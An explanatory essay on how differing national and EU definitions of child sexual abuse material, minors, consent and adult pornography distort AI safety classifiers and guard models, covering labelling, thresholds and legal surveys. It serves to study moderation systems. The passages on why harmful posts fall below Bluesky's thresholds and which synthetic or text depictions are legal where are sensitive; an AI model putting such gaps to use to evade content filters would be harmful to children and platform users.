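# How Differing Legal and Cultural Definitions of Sexual Harm Distort AI Safety Classifiers

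## From a legal rule to a classifier's verdict

A safety classifier is a model that scores content for harm so that an online service can block, review or report it. Sexual harm is a standard category, but its boundaries depend on the jurisdiction (a country, state or bloc with its own law). Jurisdictions differ on who is a minor, what counts as child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which adult material people may publish and what consent requires. The software varies much less. Companies run the same classifiers in many jurisdictions, and AI developers train chatbots to decline the same sexual requests everywhere. When the software's rule differs from the rule that applies to the user, the result is over-blocking (the service flags or refuses content that the applicable rule allows) or missed harm (it lets through content that the applicable rule forbids).

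### Where the software sits

A social network's classifier helps determine which uploads other people see. Bluesky, a network of nearly 40 million users, is unusually easy to study because it publishes its moderation labels as an open data stream. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the labels from 2025. Software attached the label "porn" a median of 5.5 seconds after posting, and the app then hid the post from anyone who had kept the default settings. Other labels depend on human moderators. They applied "sexual-figurative", a label for art, mainly when users appealed against an automatic label, so it took a median of almost eleven days.

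A guard model does similar work for a chatbot. It is a safety classifier, built on a language model, that checks the user's prompt, the chatbot's answer or both. Meta's Llama Guard is a widely used family of guard models. Another guard model, WildGuard, detects harmful prompts, harmful answers and refusals, according to *ExpGuard* (2026). The operator can swap one guard model for another without changing the chatbot.

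Refusal data are example requests, each paired with the answer or refusal the developer wants. Developers use them to teach the chatbot itself when to decline. After training, the boundary is encoded in the chatbot's weights, so there is no separate verdict to inspect or setting to adjust.

A guard model can shape that boundary too. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes training a small chatbot with a reward for output that the team's guard model, Qwen3Guard, rated safe. The chatbot's refusal rate on a test set rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. Most of the test prompts were harmful, so many of those refusals were defensible. But a version whose reward also counted helpfulness refused only 5.3% of the time, and WildGuard still rated 98.1% of its responses safe. Training can therefore pass a guard model's definition of harm on to a chatbot, but how strongly it affects the chatbot's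 behavior depends on what else the developer rewards.

### Illegal, forbidden or offensive

A post can break the law, break a company's rules or offend people, and any one of these can happen without the other two.

European law distinguishes illegal content from content that breaches a service's own terms. Under Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, a hosting service must give its reasons when it restricts content on either ground. But the Act sets no single standard of illegality, because content is illegal if it breaches Union law or the law of any Member State. An article on Verfassungsblog (2024) argued that this definition leaves open which state's law a provider should apply.

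Company policy serves purposes other than applying the law. A platform funded by advertising may restrict whatever antagonises advertisers, as *CoPE* (2025) points out, while a non-profit community may care more about whether its members feel welcome. Companies also tend to apply their own policy before considering the law. Under Meta's *Locally Illegal Content, Products, or Services* policy, when a government reports content, staff first check it against the Community Standards, the company's own rulebook, and remove it if it breaks them. Otherwise, it goes on to a legal and human-rights review. If the content breaks only local law, Meta may restrict it in that country alone, as *Content Restrictions Based on Local Law* explains. *How we assess reports of content violating local law* adds that, in uncommon cases, a country's law obliges Meta to restrict content automatically and at scale.

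Bluesky similarly runs separate labelling services for Germany, India, Turkey, Russia and Brazil to satisfy national authorities, and users there cannot switch them off. Singh and colleagues counted 115 labels from all five services together, while the main service issued more than 18 million in 2025. The 115 labels show that local law adds a small set of exceptions to a worldwide rule, and the automatic classifiers apply the worldwide rule. They do not measure how much unlawful content the five countries saw, because the services do not label content that nobody reports.

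Material can be offensive without being illegal. Many insulting posts, for example, do not meet the threshold for criminal defamation in Germany. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), which describes an attempt to detect this offence with language models, says that a model must be sensitive to the thresholds of a particular country's law and that current systems only partly manage this. Similarly, many people in a place may find sexual material indecent even though local law does not forbid it.

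A harm taxonomy, which lists and defines categories of harm, often removes these distinctions by accident. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* puts any sexual imagery, reference or description in one category, along with depictions of illegal sexual acts. A verdict of "sexual content" from Qwen3Guard could therefore concern a crime, a breach of a company's terms or a passage in a lawful novel.

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a chatbot safety test with a finer taxonomy, from the industry body MLCommons. It has one category for child sexual exploitation and another for sex-related crimes, which includes intimate image abuse (making or sharing sexual or private images of a person without consent). Pornography and erotic chat fall under a third category, "sexual content", which a tester can switch off for applications that permit them. This is an improvement, but the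 test still applies the same rules everywhere, including a fixed age of 18 for child sexual exploitation.

### From definition to label

Legislators and courts make the law, and a company's policy staff make its rules. Labellers can't apply either text directly, so someone, usually at the platform or the classifier's developer, must write a guide that defines each category and settles the hard cases. That person has a good deal of discretion. Many definitions are very short. Bluesky's public description of "porn" is "Explicit sexual images", and its description of "sexual" is "Does not include nudity".

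In *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*, Berlin and Swanda (2026), of the technology company Cisco, measured how much the wording of a definition affects labels. They had one language model label 392 test conversations under six definitions of the same category, four of them from published taxonomies. Labels differed in 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000 for hate speech, but in 209 to 587 per 1,000 for non-violent crime. The study did not cover sexual categories. However, non-violent crime was hard to label because it is a broad heading over many acts that each need their own ruling, and so is "sexual content".

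Developers disagree about what a label is for. The *AILuminate* guide tells labellers to judge by the written policy, whatever their own beliefs. Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) did nearly the opposite when they built the Polish safety classifier described in *Bielik Guard*. More than 1,500 volunteers rated 6,885 texts, with seven or eight people rating each one. If 66% of raters called a text hateful, the developers trained the model on that percentage. They regard safety as a matter of social consensus, and disagreement among raters as information.

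That is a sensible way to record what a community finds offensive but a poor way to record a statute, because a majority of volunteers cannot make a lawful image unlawful. People also struggle to follow a written rule. When Berlin and Swanda gave three human labellers a definition running to hundreds of lines, the labellers disagreed on 301 of every 1,000 conversations about non-violent crime. Three language models given the same document disagreed on 84. Unanimous labels can still be wrong, because three models can share a mistake.

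Machines already do much of this work. Qwen3Guard's developers assembled 1.19 million examples, had several of their own language models vote on missing labels, and translated material into 15 more languages. A translated example keeps its original label, so if that label reflected one country's idea of obscenity, the label on the Thai or Arabic copy does too.

Training then fits the model to the labels. Engineers choose the examples and their proportions, and the proportions alone can move the boundary between "safe" and "unsafe". The Qwen Team found that doubling the share of safe examples changed the verdict on some borderline test items from "unsafe" to "safe", even though the written policy stayed the same.

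### Scores, thresholds and errors

A trained classifier usually gives a score, often between 0 and 1, and the service acts when the score reaches a threshold. Whoever deploys the classifier normally chooses the threshold, and the choice trades false positives against false negatives.

Suppose that users upload 1,000 posts and the applicable rule forbids 50 of them.

| | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
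|---|---|---|
| Posts flagged | 60 | 32 |
| Forbidden posts flagged | 40 | 30 |
| False positives (allowed, but flagged) | 20 | 2 |
| False negatives (forbidden, but not flagged) | 10 | 20 |
| Precision (share of flagged posts that the rule forbids) | 40/60 = 67% | 30/32 = 94% |
| Recall (share of forbidden posts that the classifier flags) | 40/50 = 80% | 30/50 = 60% |

At the higher threshold, the classifier blocks 18 fewer lawful posts but misses ten more forbidden ones. False positives measure over-blocking and false negatives measure missed harm only if they are counted under the rule that applies to the user. Published figures nearly always use the rule used to label the test set.

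The Polish classifier shows this trade-off in a real product. Its developers recalibrated the threshold for the crime category between two versions of their smaller model. On 520 toxic prompts, almost all about crime, recall fell from 70.2% to 55.7% while precision rose only from 97.7% to 98.5%. On 3,000 ordinary user prompts, however, precision rose from 67% to 78%, and the share of harmless prompts flagged fell by about half, to 0.63%. Wróbel and colleagues preferred the second version because frequent false alarms lead people to turn a filter off, but a child-protection team might well prefer the first for its higher recall.

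The last step is choosing an action. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026), a guard for Bangla-language chatbots, refuses a prompt whose "unsafe" score reaches 0.43, sends uncertain cases to review and allows the rest. Another version refuses prompts from a score of 0.35, for operators who want higher recall.

On Bluesky, several parties make the decisions. An outside vendor, Hive, trains the image classifier and supplies scores for about a hundred visual categories. Bluesky's rules determine which scores count, what the thresholds are and whether the default is to hide, warn or show. Users can change many of those defaults.

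Singh and colleagues found that this division of labour leaves many harmful posts unlabelled. Human judges agreed with 83.7% of a sample of Bluesky's labels on harmful content, so precision was good. But in a random sample of 1,000 posts, the judges found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled 6, a recall of 22%. With only 27 harmful posts, the true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 41%. Part of the shortfall comes from labels that people apply after a complaint. Among harms that the automatic system is meant to catch, it caught 6 of 10.

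The researchers then looked for unlabelled posts that resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful posts that the automatic system had missed. Hive's classifier had given 22 of them raised scores that stayed below Bluesky's threshold. It had given the other 14 high scores only in categories that Bluesky's rules didn't use. (The researchers relied on rules that Bluesky published in 2024, which may have changed since.) Both groups got through because of how Bluesky turned scores into labels, so replacing the image model would not have fixed the problem.

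### Two kinds of distortion

Some classifier errors have nothing to do with differing definitions. When Wróbel and colleagues ran Llama Guard 3 on Polish prompts, only 13.6% of what its larger version flagged was unsafe by Llama Guard's own taxonomy. The model was misapplying its own rule, probably because it handled Polish badly. Better Polish training data would help, but it would do little for a classifier that correctly follows its rule in a place where that rule doesn't apply.

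The simpler of the two distortions occurs when a classifier faithfully applies one jurisdiction's rule in another. If one jurisdiction forbids the public display of adult nudity and another permits it, a classifier trained on the first jurisdiction's labels will over-block in the second, and one trained on the second's labels will miss harm in the first. In the worked example above, if a second jurisdiction allows 25 of the 40 posts that the classifier correctly flagged in its home jurisdiction, the same classifier's precision drops from 67% to 25% there.

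Nobody has to decide to export a rule in this way. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) note in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* that Llama Guard 4 judges content by its built-in taxonomy unless the operator supplies another. They had to override that taxonomy to test the model on Bluesky's policy. The rules also don't have to come from different countries. *ShieldGemma 2* (2025), a paper on an image classifier, shows pictures that an existing dataset had labelled "sexual" and that the classifier's developers relabelled as complying with their own policy on sexually explicit content. Either label could be right under its own definition. Errors of this kind are at least regular, so someone who knows both rules can predict them.

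The other distortion comes from mixing datasets. *Shieldstral* (2026) observes that public safety datasets follow different taxonomies. A developer who needs a lot of data is tempted to pool them anyway. If similar images are labeled "unsafe" in one dataset and "safe" in another, and the training data doesn't indicate which rule produced each label, the model learns a boundary somewhere between the two rules. That boundary may not match any jurisdiction's law or any company's policy. Its errors are also harder to predict, because they depend on which dataset contributed more examples of a given type.

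Figures from the Qwen Team suggest that a classifier performs worse when its boundary falls between two policies. The team used two public test sets, Aegis, which follows a stricter policy, and OpenAI's moderation set, which follows a looser one. A Qwen3Guard model that could answer only "safe" or "unsafe" scored 86.1 on Aegis and 70.2 on OpenAI's set, on a 100-point measure (F1) that combines precision and recall. The developers then trained a version with a middle label, "controversial". It scored 90.9 on Aegis when controversial items counted as unsafe, and 80.2 on OpenAI's set when they counted as safe. The single boundary therefore fitted neither policy as well as a boundary chosen for it. Neither policy is a national law. Choosing the better setting after seeing the scores also inflates the result a little, but the ten-point gap on OpenAI's set is too large for that to explain.

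The remedy worked because one policy was roughly a stricter version of the other. Moving a threshold only enlarges or shrinks the set of flagged items, so if two jurisdictions each forbid something the other allows, no pair of thresholds on one score can reproduce both rules.

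## How laws differ on who is a minor and what counts as a depiction

Some material counts as CSAM everywhere, and INTERPOL lists some of it in an international list called Baseline. Beyond that core, countries differ on how young the person must be, whether real or apparent age counts, whether drawings, AI-generated pictures or text qualify, and how much nudity or sexual focus the law requires. A labeller has to settle each of these points before choosing a label.

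The widest comparison comes from INHOPE, a network of hotlines that take public reports of suspected CSAM. Its *Global CSAM Legislative Overview Executive Summary* (Kuo and Raidma, 2024) covers 61 countries, 47 of them in Europe. The table gives its counts. The number in brackets is how many of the countries in the "illegal" column attach some condition.

| Type of material | Illegal | Depends wholly on context | Not illegal | No information |
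|---|---|---|---|---|
| A minor who looks like an adult | 61 (7) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An adult who looks like a minor | 27 (9) | 2 | 23 | 9 |
| Realistic images representing a minor | 55 (3) | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Digitally generated material | 40 (5) | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Drawings, manga and other art | 44 (9) | 6 | 10 | 1 |
| Text | 27 (9) | 4 | 21 | 9 |
| Fictional text | 24 (10) | 5 | 22 | 10 |
| Sexualised modelling or posing | 29 (9) | 6 | 16 | 10 |
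| Sexualised images of children | 40 (11) | 5 | 12 | 4 |

These figures are based on what hotlines and governments told INHOPE, and the entries for the United States and Iceland date from 2020. Canada is missing, and one of the country lists behind the table includes Brazil and New Zealand, which are not among the 61. The counts are a fair guide to how much countries disagree, but they are unsuitable for use in a filter as a list of national rules.

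Countries also use different legal terms for this material. Only nine of the 61 countries use "child sexual abuse material" or "child sexual exploitation material" in their legislation, while 46 use "child pornography" or something close to it. Finnish law refers to an image depicting a child in a sexual manner, and UK law has separate terms for photographs, "pseudo-photographs" and other prohibited images. A labelling guide that defines "CSAM" as "whatever local law calls CSAM" therefore leaves the term undefined in most of these countries.

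### The age limit is not the age of consent

Laws on sexual depictions of minors usually set the age limit at 18. Article 2 of Directive 2011/93/EU, which sets minimum standards for the criminal law of EU member states, defines a child as anyone below 18. US federal criminal law, Canada's Criminal Code and Japan's child pornography statute use the same age.

The German Criminal Code divides minors between two sections. Section 184b, on child pornography, covers people under 14. Section 184c, on youth pornography, covers those aged 14 to 17 and carries lower penalties. A labelling guide that copies its age limit from the German definition of child pornography will therefore leave out 14- to 17-year-olds, whom German law also protects. In Estonia, the age limit depends on the content. Kuo and Raidma report that the ban on merely "sexualised" images applies when the child is under 14.

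Directive 2011/93/EU defines a child as anyone under 18 but lets each member state set the age of sexual consent, below which the law prohibits sexual activity with a child. In Austria, that age is 14. A 16-year-old there may therefore have a lawful sexual relationship, but a sexually explicit photograph of the same person still falls within the Directive's definition of child pornography.

Confusing the age of consent with the age below which sexual images count as child abuse material can make an image classifier miss abuse or a text classifier block legitimate content. If the labelling guide for an image classifier defines a minor as someone below the age of consent, labellers will mark every sexual image of an Austrian aged 14 to 17 as adult pornography, and a service that allows adult pornography would let it through. If the guide for a chatbot's guard model treats all sexual activity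 under 18 as abuse, the model will flag a 17-year-old's question about contraception or a news report on a relationship that broke no law.

Solicitation laws can set yet another age limit. In Japan, according to Kuo and Raidma, it is illegal to ask a child under 16 to meet for obscene purposes or to send sexual images, but if the child is 13 to 15, the offence requires the person asking to be at least five years older. A classifier applying that rule to chat messages would need to know both people's ages, while one applying Japan's depiction law to pictures would need only one age and would use a different limit.

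The age of consent matters for some depictions, which is probably why people confuse it with the age that defines a minor in laws on depictions. Many countries make allowances for teenagers who take sexual pictures of themselves, and the committee that oversees the Lanzarote Convention, a Council of Europe treaty on the sexual abuse of children, issued guidance on the subject in 2019. In Denmark, someone over 15 may share such a picture with a boyfriend or girlfriend, but it is illegal for others to obtain, possess or distribute it. Estonia permits voluntary sharing between people under 18 for personal use, without payment, provided that their involvement in the sexual activity is not itself a crime. These exemptions depend on who made the picture, who holds it and whether everyone agreed. An image classifier can't apply them, however good its training data, because the pixels don't contain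 that information.

### Actual age and apparent age

The law often depends on a person's actual age, but an image rarely comes with proof of it. A classifier estimates apparent age, which is how old the person looks, and most human labellers can also judge only by appearance.

All 61 countries prohibit sexually explicit material showing a minor who looks like an adult, though in seven the prohibition depends on circumstances, usually on what evidence there is of the person's age. Danish hotline staff treat the material as CSAM if they find it very likely that the person is a minor, and France and Slovenia require evidence that the person is one. A classifier that relies on appearance alone will tend to miss such material in all these countries. Changing its harm taxonomy will not help, because its input does not include the person's actual age.

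Material showing an adult who looks like a minor is illegal in 27 countries and not illegal in 23. Spain's definition includes a person who appears to be a minor, unless that person turns out to have been 18 or older when the images were obtained. In practice, France treats the material as CSAM if there is no evidence that the person is over 18, or if a viewer could easily take the person for a minor. Proof that the person was an adult therefore excludes the material from Spain's definition, but may not be enough in France. Section 163.1 of Canada's Criminal Code covers a person who "is or is depicted as being" under 18, so it can apply to an adult portrayed as a minor.

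Suppose a classifier flags a sexually explicit picture of a 22-year-old because the person looks 16. The flag is a false positive if the rule is about actual age, but it can be correct if the rule is about apparent age.

Swedish law applies different age tests to different acts. Producing the material is illegal if the person is under 18, however mature they look. Someone who distributes, sells or possesses it is criminally responsible only if the person's age is evident from the image and its context. The same picture can therefore be illegal to make but not to possess, so a labeller who has to mark it "CSAM" or "not CSAM" must decide which act the label refers to.

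Apparent age matters more for AI-generated people because a person who never existed has no actual age. An exception like Spain's, for someone who looks like a minor but turns out to be an adult, cannot apply to them. The only basis for treating them as minors is their appearance or what the accompanying text states about them.

### Photographs, drawings and generated images

Laws use roughly three tests for images not made with a camera. Some laws apply only if the image is based on a real child, some apply only if it looks real, and others cover any portrayal of a child, however stylised. A taxonomy with a single category for "synthetic CSAM" merges all three.

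Japan's child pornography law applies mainly to depictions of real children. Drawings are not illegal as child pornography, but in 2020 a court ruled that computer graphics depicting real children did qualify. Explicit digital material can still be illegal in Japan as obscenity, whoever it depicts. In Italy, drawings are generally legal, but a drawing based on a photograph of actual abuse can be illegal. A labeller applying either country's rule needs to know where the image came from.

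In the Netherlands, a drawing is illegal only if it realistically represents a child. Directive 2011/93/EU similarly covers "realistic images of a child" in sexually explicit conduct, but member states may go further, and many do. The UK has separate offences for non-photographic images and for indecent photographs and pseudo-photographs. Canada's law covers a person "depicted as being" under 18, whether or not that person exists.

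US federal law combines several of these tests. Section 2256 of Title 18 defines child pornography to include images made using a real minor, images altered so that an identifiable minor appears to take part, and computer-generated images that are "indistinguishable" from those of a real minor. It excludes drawings and cartoons from that last group, but a separate statute covers obscene ones. Congress wrote the "indistinguishable" wording after the Supreme Court struck down a broader version in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), and lawyers still dispute how far the government can punish wholly synthetic images. For the United States, INHOPE's table has "no information" on digitally generated material and lists realistic images as "not illegal", subject to context, so a company that configured a filter from those entries would miss most of what the statute contains.

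The survey's most likely figure to be quoted, that 40 countries prohibit digitally generated CSAM, probably understates how many prohibit photorealistic AI images. "Digitally generated" can include obvious computer graphics. A separate question covered realistic images, which 55 countries prohibit. Denmark, Finland and Moldova are listed as "not illegal" for digitally generated material but "illegal" for realistic images. Finland explains that material is legal when it is distinctly digitally generated. A photorealistic AI image doesn't fit that description, so the answer about realistic images presumably applies.

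The ten "no information" entries also distort comparisons. Of all 61 countries, fewer prohibit digitally generated material (40) than drawings (44). Among the countries with an answer, the order reverses, with 78% (40 of 51) prohibiting digitally generated material and 73% (44 of 60) prohibiting drawings. Both gaps are too small to mean much.

"AI-generated" is the wrong attribute to record when labelling images for a classifier, because no law described here depends on which tool made the picture. The labeller needs to record whether the image looks real, whether it shows an identifiable child and whether anyone made it from a real photograph. Labellers often can't determine the last two from the image alone.

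### Text and sound

Countries are more evenly split over text than over other kinds of depiction. Text depictions of CSAM are illegal in 27 countries and not illegal in 21, while fictional text depictions are illegal in 24 and not illegal in 22. This matters for chatbots because most of their output is text.

The distinction between fact and fiction seldom changes the answer in this survey. The number of countries answering "illegal" drops from 27 for accounts of real abuse to 24 for fiction, but only Thailand punishes the former and protects the latter. Argentina moves from "illegal" to "depends on context", and Montenegro moves to "no information". In nearly all the other countries, the answer is the same for both questions.

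The conditions vary more. In Portugal, text counts as a crime only within a conversation with a minor. Cambodia exempts text written for medical reasons. In the Czech Republic, the author's intention matters. Spain's statutory definition of child pornography requires some form of visual representation, which excludes text and sound, although investigators may use an audio track as evidence of what a video is. Canada's Criminal Code includes written material only if it advocates or counsels a sexual offence against a minor, or consists mainly of describing one for a sexual purpose. Section 4(n) of the Philippines' Republic Act 11930 prohibits making children "conversational subjects of sexual fantasies" on any online platform, which could apply to a chat that most people would not call a depiction.

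A guard model that checks a chatbot's answers has all the evidence in the text, with no birth date or photograph missing, so the difficulty comes from differing legal definitions. Even a model that interpreted the text perfectly could not determine whether it was legal without information about the country and, under some of these laws, the author's purpose or the recipient's age.

Countries also differ on audio of real abuse, which is illegal as CSAM in 30 and not in 15. The UK is among the 15, but a recording that gives instructions is still illegal there under the law against paedophile manuals. A classifier trained only on whether material is illegal as CSAM would wrongly label that recording legal.

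### Nudity, posing and sexual purpose

Most laws include a test of whether an image is sexual, because photographs of naked children are often innocent and photographs of clothed children can be illegal. These tests differ between jurisdictions.

Directive 2011/93/EU covers any depiction of a child's sexual organs "for primarily sexual purposes", and Spain's definition repeats that phrase. Japan's test includes the effect on the viewer, requiring that the picture display or emphasise a sexual part of the child's body and also arouse or stimulate the viewer's sexual desire. Cambodia has no specific law on sexualised posing, but it counts any content showing naked private parts as CSAM. This is close to a plain nudity rule and is the easiest of these tests for a machine to apply.

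French courts have developed their own definition, since the relevant article of the Criminal Code does not contain the word "sexualised". They consider the picture's focus, the pose, the clothing and the surroundings, so a picture of a clothed child can qualify. They exclude pictures of naturism that do not focus on the child's body. A detector that scores exposed skin would miss some pictures that meet this definition and flag others that do not.

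In the Czech Republic and Italy, the legality of sexualised modelling also depends on why someone produced it. In Italy, images made and used solely for commercial or promotional purposes are not a felony. Neither a classifier nor a labeller can observe that purpose by looking at the picture.

The survey suggests that the hotlines did not share one meaning of "sexualised". The UK hotline answered "illegal" for sexualised modelling or posing and "not illegal" for sexualised images of children, while those in Albania and Cyprus gave the opposite answers. National law may explain each combination, but it is at least as likely that the respondents interpreted the two overlapping phrases differently. If specialists who assess this material for a living can't be sure they share a meaning, labellers working from a one-line category description are unlikely to interpret the term consistently.

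Under German law, a sexual comment on a legal photograph of a child may itself be illegal or harmful, and may have to be removed while the photograph stays. The label then has to apply to the comment or the whole post, which an image classifier that scores only the picture cannot represent.

### What the treaties fix and what they leave open

Four international instruments are meant to bring these laws closer together. All four set minimum standards, so states may punish more than the text requires, but they also contain opt-outs that let states punish less.

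The oldest is the Council of Europe's *Cybercrime (Convention)* (2001), usually called the Budapest Convention. Article 9 covers visual material showing sexually explicit conduct that involves a minor, a person who appears to be a minor, or a realistic image of a minor. A minor is anyone under 18, but a state may lower the limit to 16. A state may also choose not to punish procuring or possessing the material, and not to apply the parts on apparent minors and realistic images. A state that used every option would have to punish only the production, offering and distribution of pictures of actual people under 16. A classifier built on that minimum would miss most of what the other laws described above prohibit.

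The Council of Europe's Lanzarote Convention (2007) covers child sexual exploitation and abuse more generally. It sets the age limit at 18 and does not let states lower it. Article 20 covers real or simulated sexually explicit conduct and depictions of a child's sexual organs for primarily sexual purposes. States may opt out of punishing the production and possession of material that consists only of simulated representations or realistic images of a child who does not exist. They may do the same for images that children above the age of consent make and keep by agreement for their own private use. The opt-outs do not extend to distribution. Of the 61 countries in INHOPE's survey, 48 are parties to this convention, so most of the disagreement in the table is among states that have accepted the same text.

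Directive 2011/93/EU binds EU member states more tightly but still leaves them some choices. States may decide whether to punish cases where the person who appears to be a child was an adult at the time. They may exempt realistic images that the producer keeps solely for private use, if no real child was involved and there is no risk of dissemination. They may also exempt private material that children over the age of consent have agreed to. The directive's recitals also exclude personal communication between consenting peers from the definition of a "pornographic performance", a live exhibition aimed at an audience.

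The choices in all three texts concern the same points: apparent age, images of nonexistent children and teenagers' private pictures. National laws also differ on these points. The treaties have made the differences more orderly but have not removed them.

The newest instrument is the UN Convention against Cybercrime, adopted by the General Assembly on 24 December 2024. It needs forty ratifications to take effect. Article 14 covers visual material depicting anyone under 18 in a sexualised way. Each state decides whether to cover text as well, because the article's definition "may include written or audio content". States may limit the offence to material about an existing person. They may also exclude images children make of themselves and some private, consensual material.

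Gennarini (2025), writing for C-Fam, a socially conservative campaign group, objects to those options in *UN Cybercrime Treaty Opens the Door to Child Pornography and Pedophilia* because ratifying states "may" decriminalise material that has counted as illegal child pornography until now, including virtual images and sexting by minors. The complaint describes the wording correctly but overstates its effect. The convention does not repeal any national law, and states can keep wider offences. The options are not new either. The Budapest Convention has allowed states to leave out realistic images since 2001, and the Lanzarote Convention contains versions of both exceptions. The remaining objection is that a UN treaty may bring in many states that never joined either European convention, and that it gives them a narrower minimum than some campaigners wanted.

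During the negotiations, governments had argued over the phrase "without right", which limits an offence to people who have no lawful reason for what they do. According to Digital Watch, Switzerland and others defended the phrase as necessary for national authorities to act against criminal material online, while Uganda and the Democratic Republic of the Congo opposed it. Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Consultation* reports that delegates at an earlier session also debated the definition of a child and the age of consent, and that some wanted a clear age limit so that protection would be consistent across jurisdictions.

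Within the EU, the same picture can also fall under two laws. A 2024 directive on violence against women requires states to punish the sharing of intimate or manipulated images without consent, and it explicitly protects girls. Rigotti et al. (2025), in *Overlapping offences, divergent logics*, point out that this may overlap with the offences in the 2011 Directive. Consent decides whether sharing an adult's picture is an offence, but sharing a 17-year-old's may be an offence even with consent. If a taxonomy makes labellers choose between "CSAM" and "intimate image abuse", they have to discard a correct label when both apply.

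### The EU rules in December 2026

These definitions, which until recently applied mostly to people who made, shared or held the material, now apply to AI systems too. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added point (bb) to the AI Act's list of prohibited practices in Article 5(1). The new point bans placing on the market, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates CSAM. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as INHOPE's *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026) explains, and covers providers outside the EU whose systems reach the EU market.

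A provider breaks the rule if the system is intended to produce such material, or if the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical modification and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. A deployer, meaning whoever uses the system, breaks it only by using the system to produce such material. National "without right" defences still apply and can cover authorised testing.

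The recitals list measures that could count as safeguards, including refusal training, content classification and filtering. Whether a general-purpose image generator is lawful in the EU may thus depend partly on its safety classifier, which requires a definition of CSAM.

The Regulation has no definition of its own and borrows points (c) and (e) of Article 2 of Directive 2011/93/EU. Those points cover children under 18, people who appear to be children, and realistic images, including photorealistic pictures of children who don't exist. Their terms are visual, so they seem unlikely to cover a purely written story, even though many member states prohibit such stories under their own criminal law. A text-only chatbot could therefore be outside point (bb) and still produce output that is illegal in Germany or Ireland.

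The AI Act takes its definition from Article 2 of the Directive and does not refer to Article 5, which lets member states exempt images of adults who look like minors, or realistic images kept for private use. On a plain reading, then, the ban on AI systems uses one definition across all 27 member states, while the criminal law on the resulting pictures still varies. A developer would have a single EU standard for what an image generator must not produce, but a platform moderating uploads would still face different national rules. No court has yet ruled on whether a national exemption could still apply through the "without right" defence.

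The definition may soon change, because negotiators for the Parliament and the Council agreed on a revision of the Directive on 22 June 2026. The European Parliament's *Combating child sexual abuse* (2026) lists updated definitions, higher maximum penalties, longer limitation periods, and new offences concerning abuse manuals, livestreamed abuse and grooming. The revision also covers AI-generated CSAM, deepfakes and AI systems designed or adapted to produce the material. Member states would still set their own age of sexual consent and have three years to change their laws, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU deal on combating child sexual abuse* (2026).

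The revision is not yet law. The EPP Group, the Parliament's largest political group, said in *Justice for child sexual abuse victims must not expire* that the Civil Liberties Committee was due to endorse the deal on 4 November. On 2 December INHOPE wrote that the text still required formal adoption. When the EU replaces a directive, it normally provides that references to the old text count as references to the new one. If it does so here, the definition behind the AI Act's ban will change on the EU's timetable, while the national laws behind upload moderation will change one by one over the following three years. At both stages, developers will need to review the labels they assign today under the 2011 wording.

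## How laws differ on adult sexual content and consent

Consent rarely makes a sexual image of a child lawful, but it often determines whether a sexual image of an adult is lawful. Jurisdictions differ considerably on whether anyone may publish sexual material showing adults. They differ less on whether the consent of the people shown matters, but a classifier can seldom tell whether they consented.

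### Lawful, restricted by age or banned

Germany, India and Japan have different laws on a video of two adults having sex, even if both agreed to its being made and published. In Germany, a company may sell it to adults, but section 184 of the Criminal Code makes it an offence to give anyone under 18 access, and online providers must ensure that only adults can reach it. In India, section 67A of the Information Technology Act makes it an offence to publish or transmit sexually explicit acts electronically, and an age check is no defence. Japan's Penal Code bans the distribution of obscene material, so producers customarily blur the genitals to be able to sell the video.

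The United States protects the video as free speech unless it is obscene. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Miller v. California* (1973), a work is obscene only if the average person, applying community standards, would find that it appeals to prurient interest, and if it is also patently offensive and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value. Community standards vary, so juries in two American cities could reach opposite verdicts on the same video. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine et al., 2026) observes that these criteria require a judgment about context that can't be made from an image alone.

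US states can also impose age checks. A Texas law requires them on commercial sites where more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors, and the Supreme Court upheld it in 2025. A site with mixed content has to measure that share, and if it uses a classifier to do so, the classifier's definition of "sexual" affects whether the site needs age checks.

A label such as "shows sexual intercourse" would be correct in all four countries, and a service could respond to it differently in each, such as with an age check in Germany and a block in India. In Japan, the service would also need a label for whether the genitals are visibly blurred. A label such as "obscene" is much harder to use across countries because it already includes one community's judgment.

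*Sensitive Image Classification by Vision Transformers* (He, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) makes some allowance for varying definitions by adding a "porn-indicative" class between "clean" and "pornography", for suggestive images in which no sexual organs are obviously exposed. This helps where countries draw the line at different degrees of explicitness, but not where the law depends on artistic value or community standards. The pornographic and porn-indicative images came mostly from a collection of Reddit posts marked "not safe for work", so Reddit's customs influenced what those classes contain.

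### When the subject itself counts as harmful

Some laws restrict minors' access to material because of its subject, even if it is not sexually explicit. Hungary's parliament passed one in 2021 that curtailed LGBTI+ content, particularly for minors, through a new section 6/A of the Child Protection Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The package covered audiovisual media, advertising and school curricula (Sorbán, *CJEU*, 2026). It applied to material that portrayed or promoted homosexuality, gender reassignment or a gender identity different from the sex assigned at birth.

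A classifier built for that rule would have had to flag a picture book about a child with two mothers, or an advertisement with a gay couple choosing a sofa. A detector of nudity or sexual acts would flag neither. A developer could have stretched the "sexual content" label to include them, but the model would have learned to treat gay couples as more sexual than straight ones, and it would have over-blocked content about them in every other country that used it. A separate label for content about gay people avoids that error, but there is a good reason not to build one, because any operator could use it to hide a minority.

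On 21 April 2026 the EU's highest court ruled against Hungary. Its press release, *Values of the European Union* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), confirms that member states have some freedom to define what content is harmful to minors, because no EU-wide rules define it. But they must respect the ban on discrimination, and Hungary's law assumed that any portrayal of the subjects it restricted harmed children, whatever its content. The ruling therefore removes one criterion but still allows each of the 27 member states to have its own definition.

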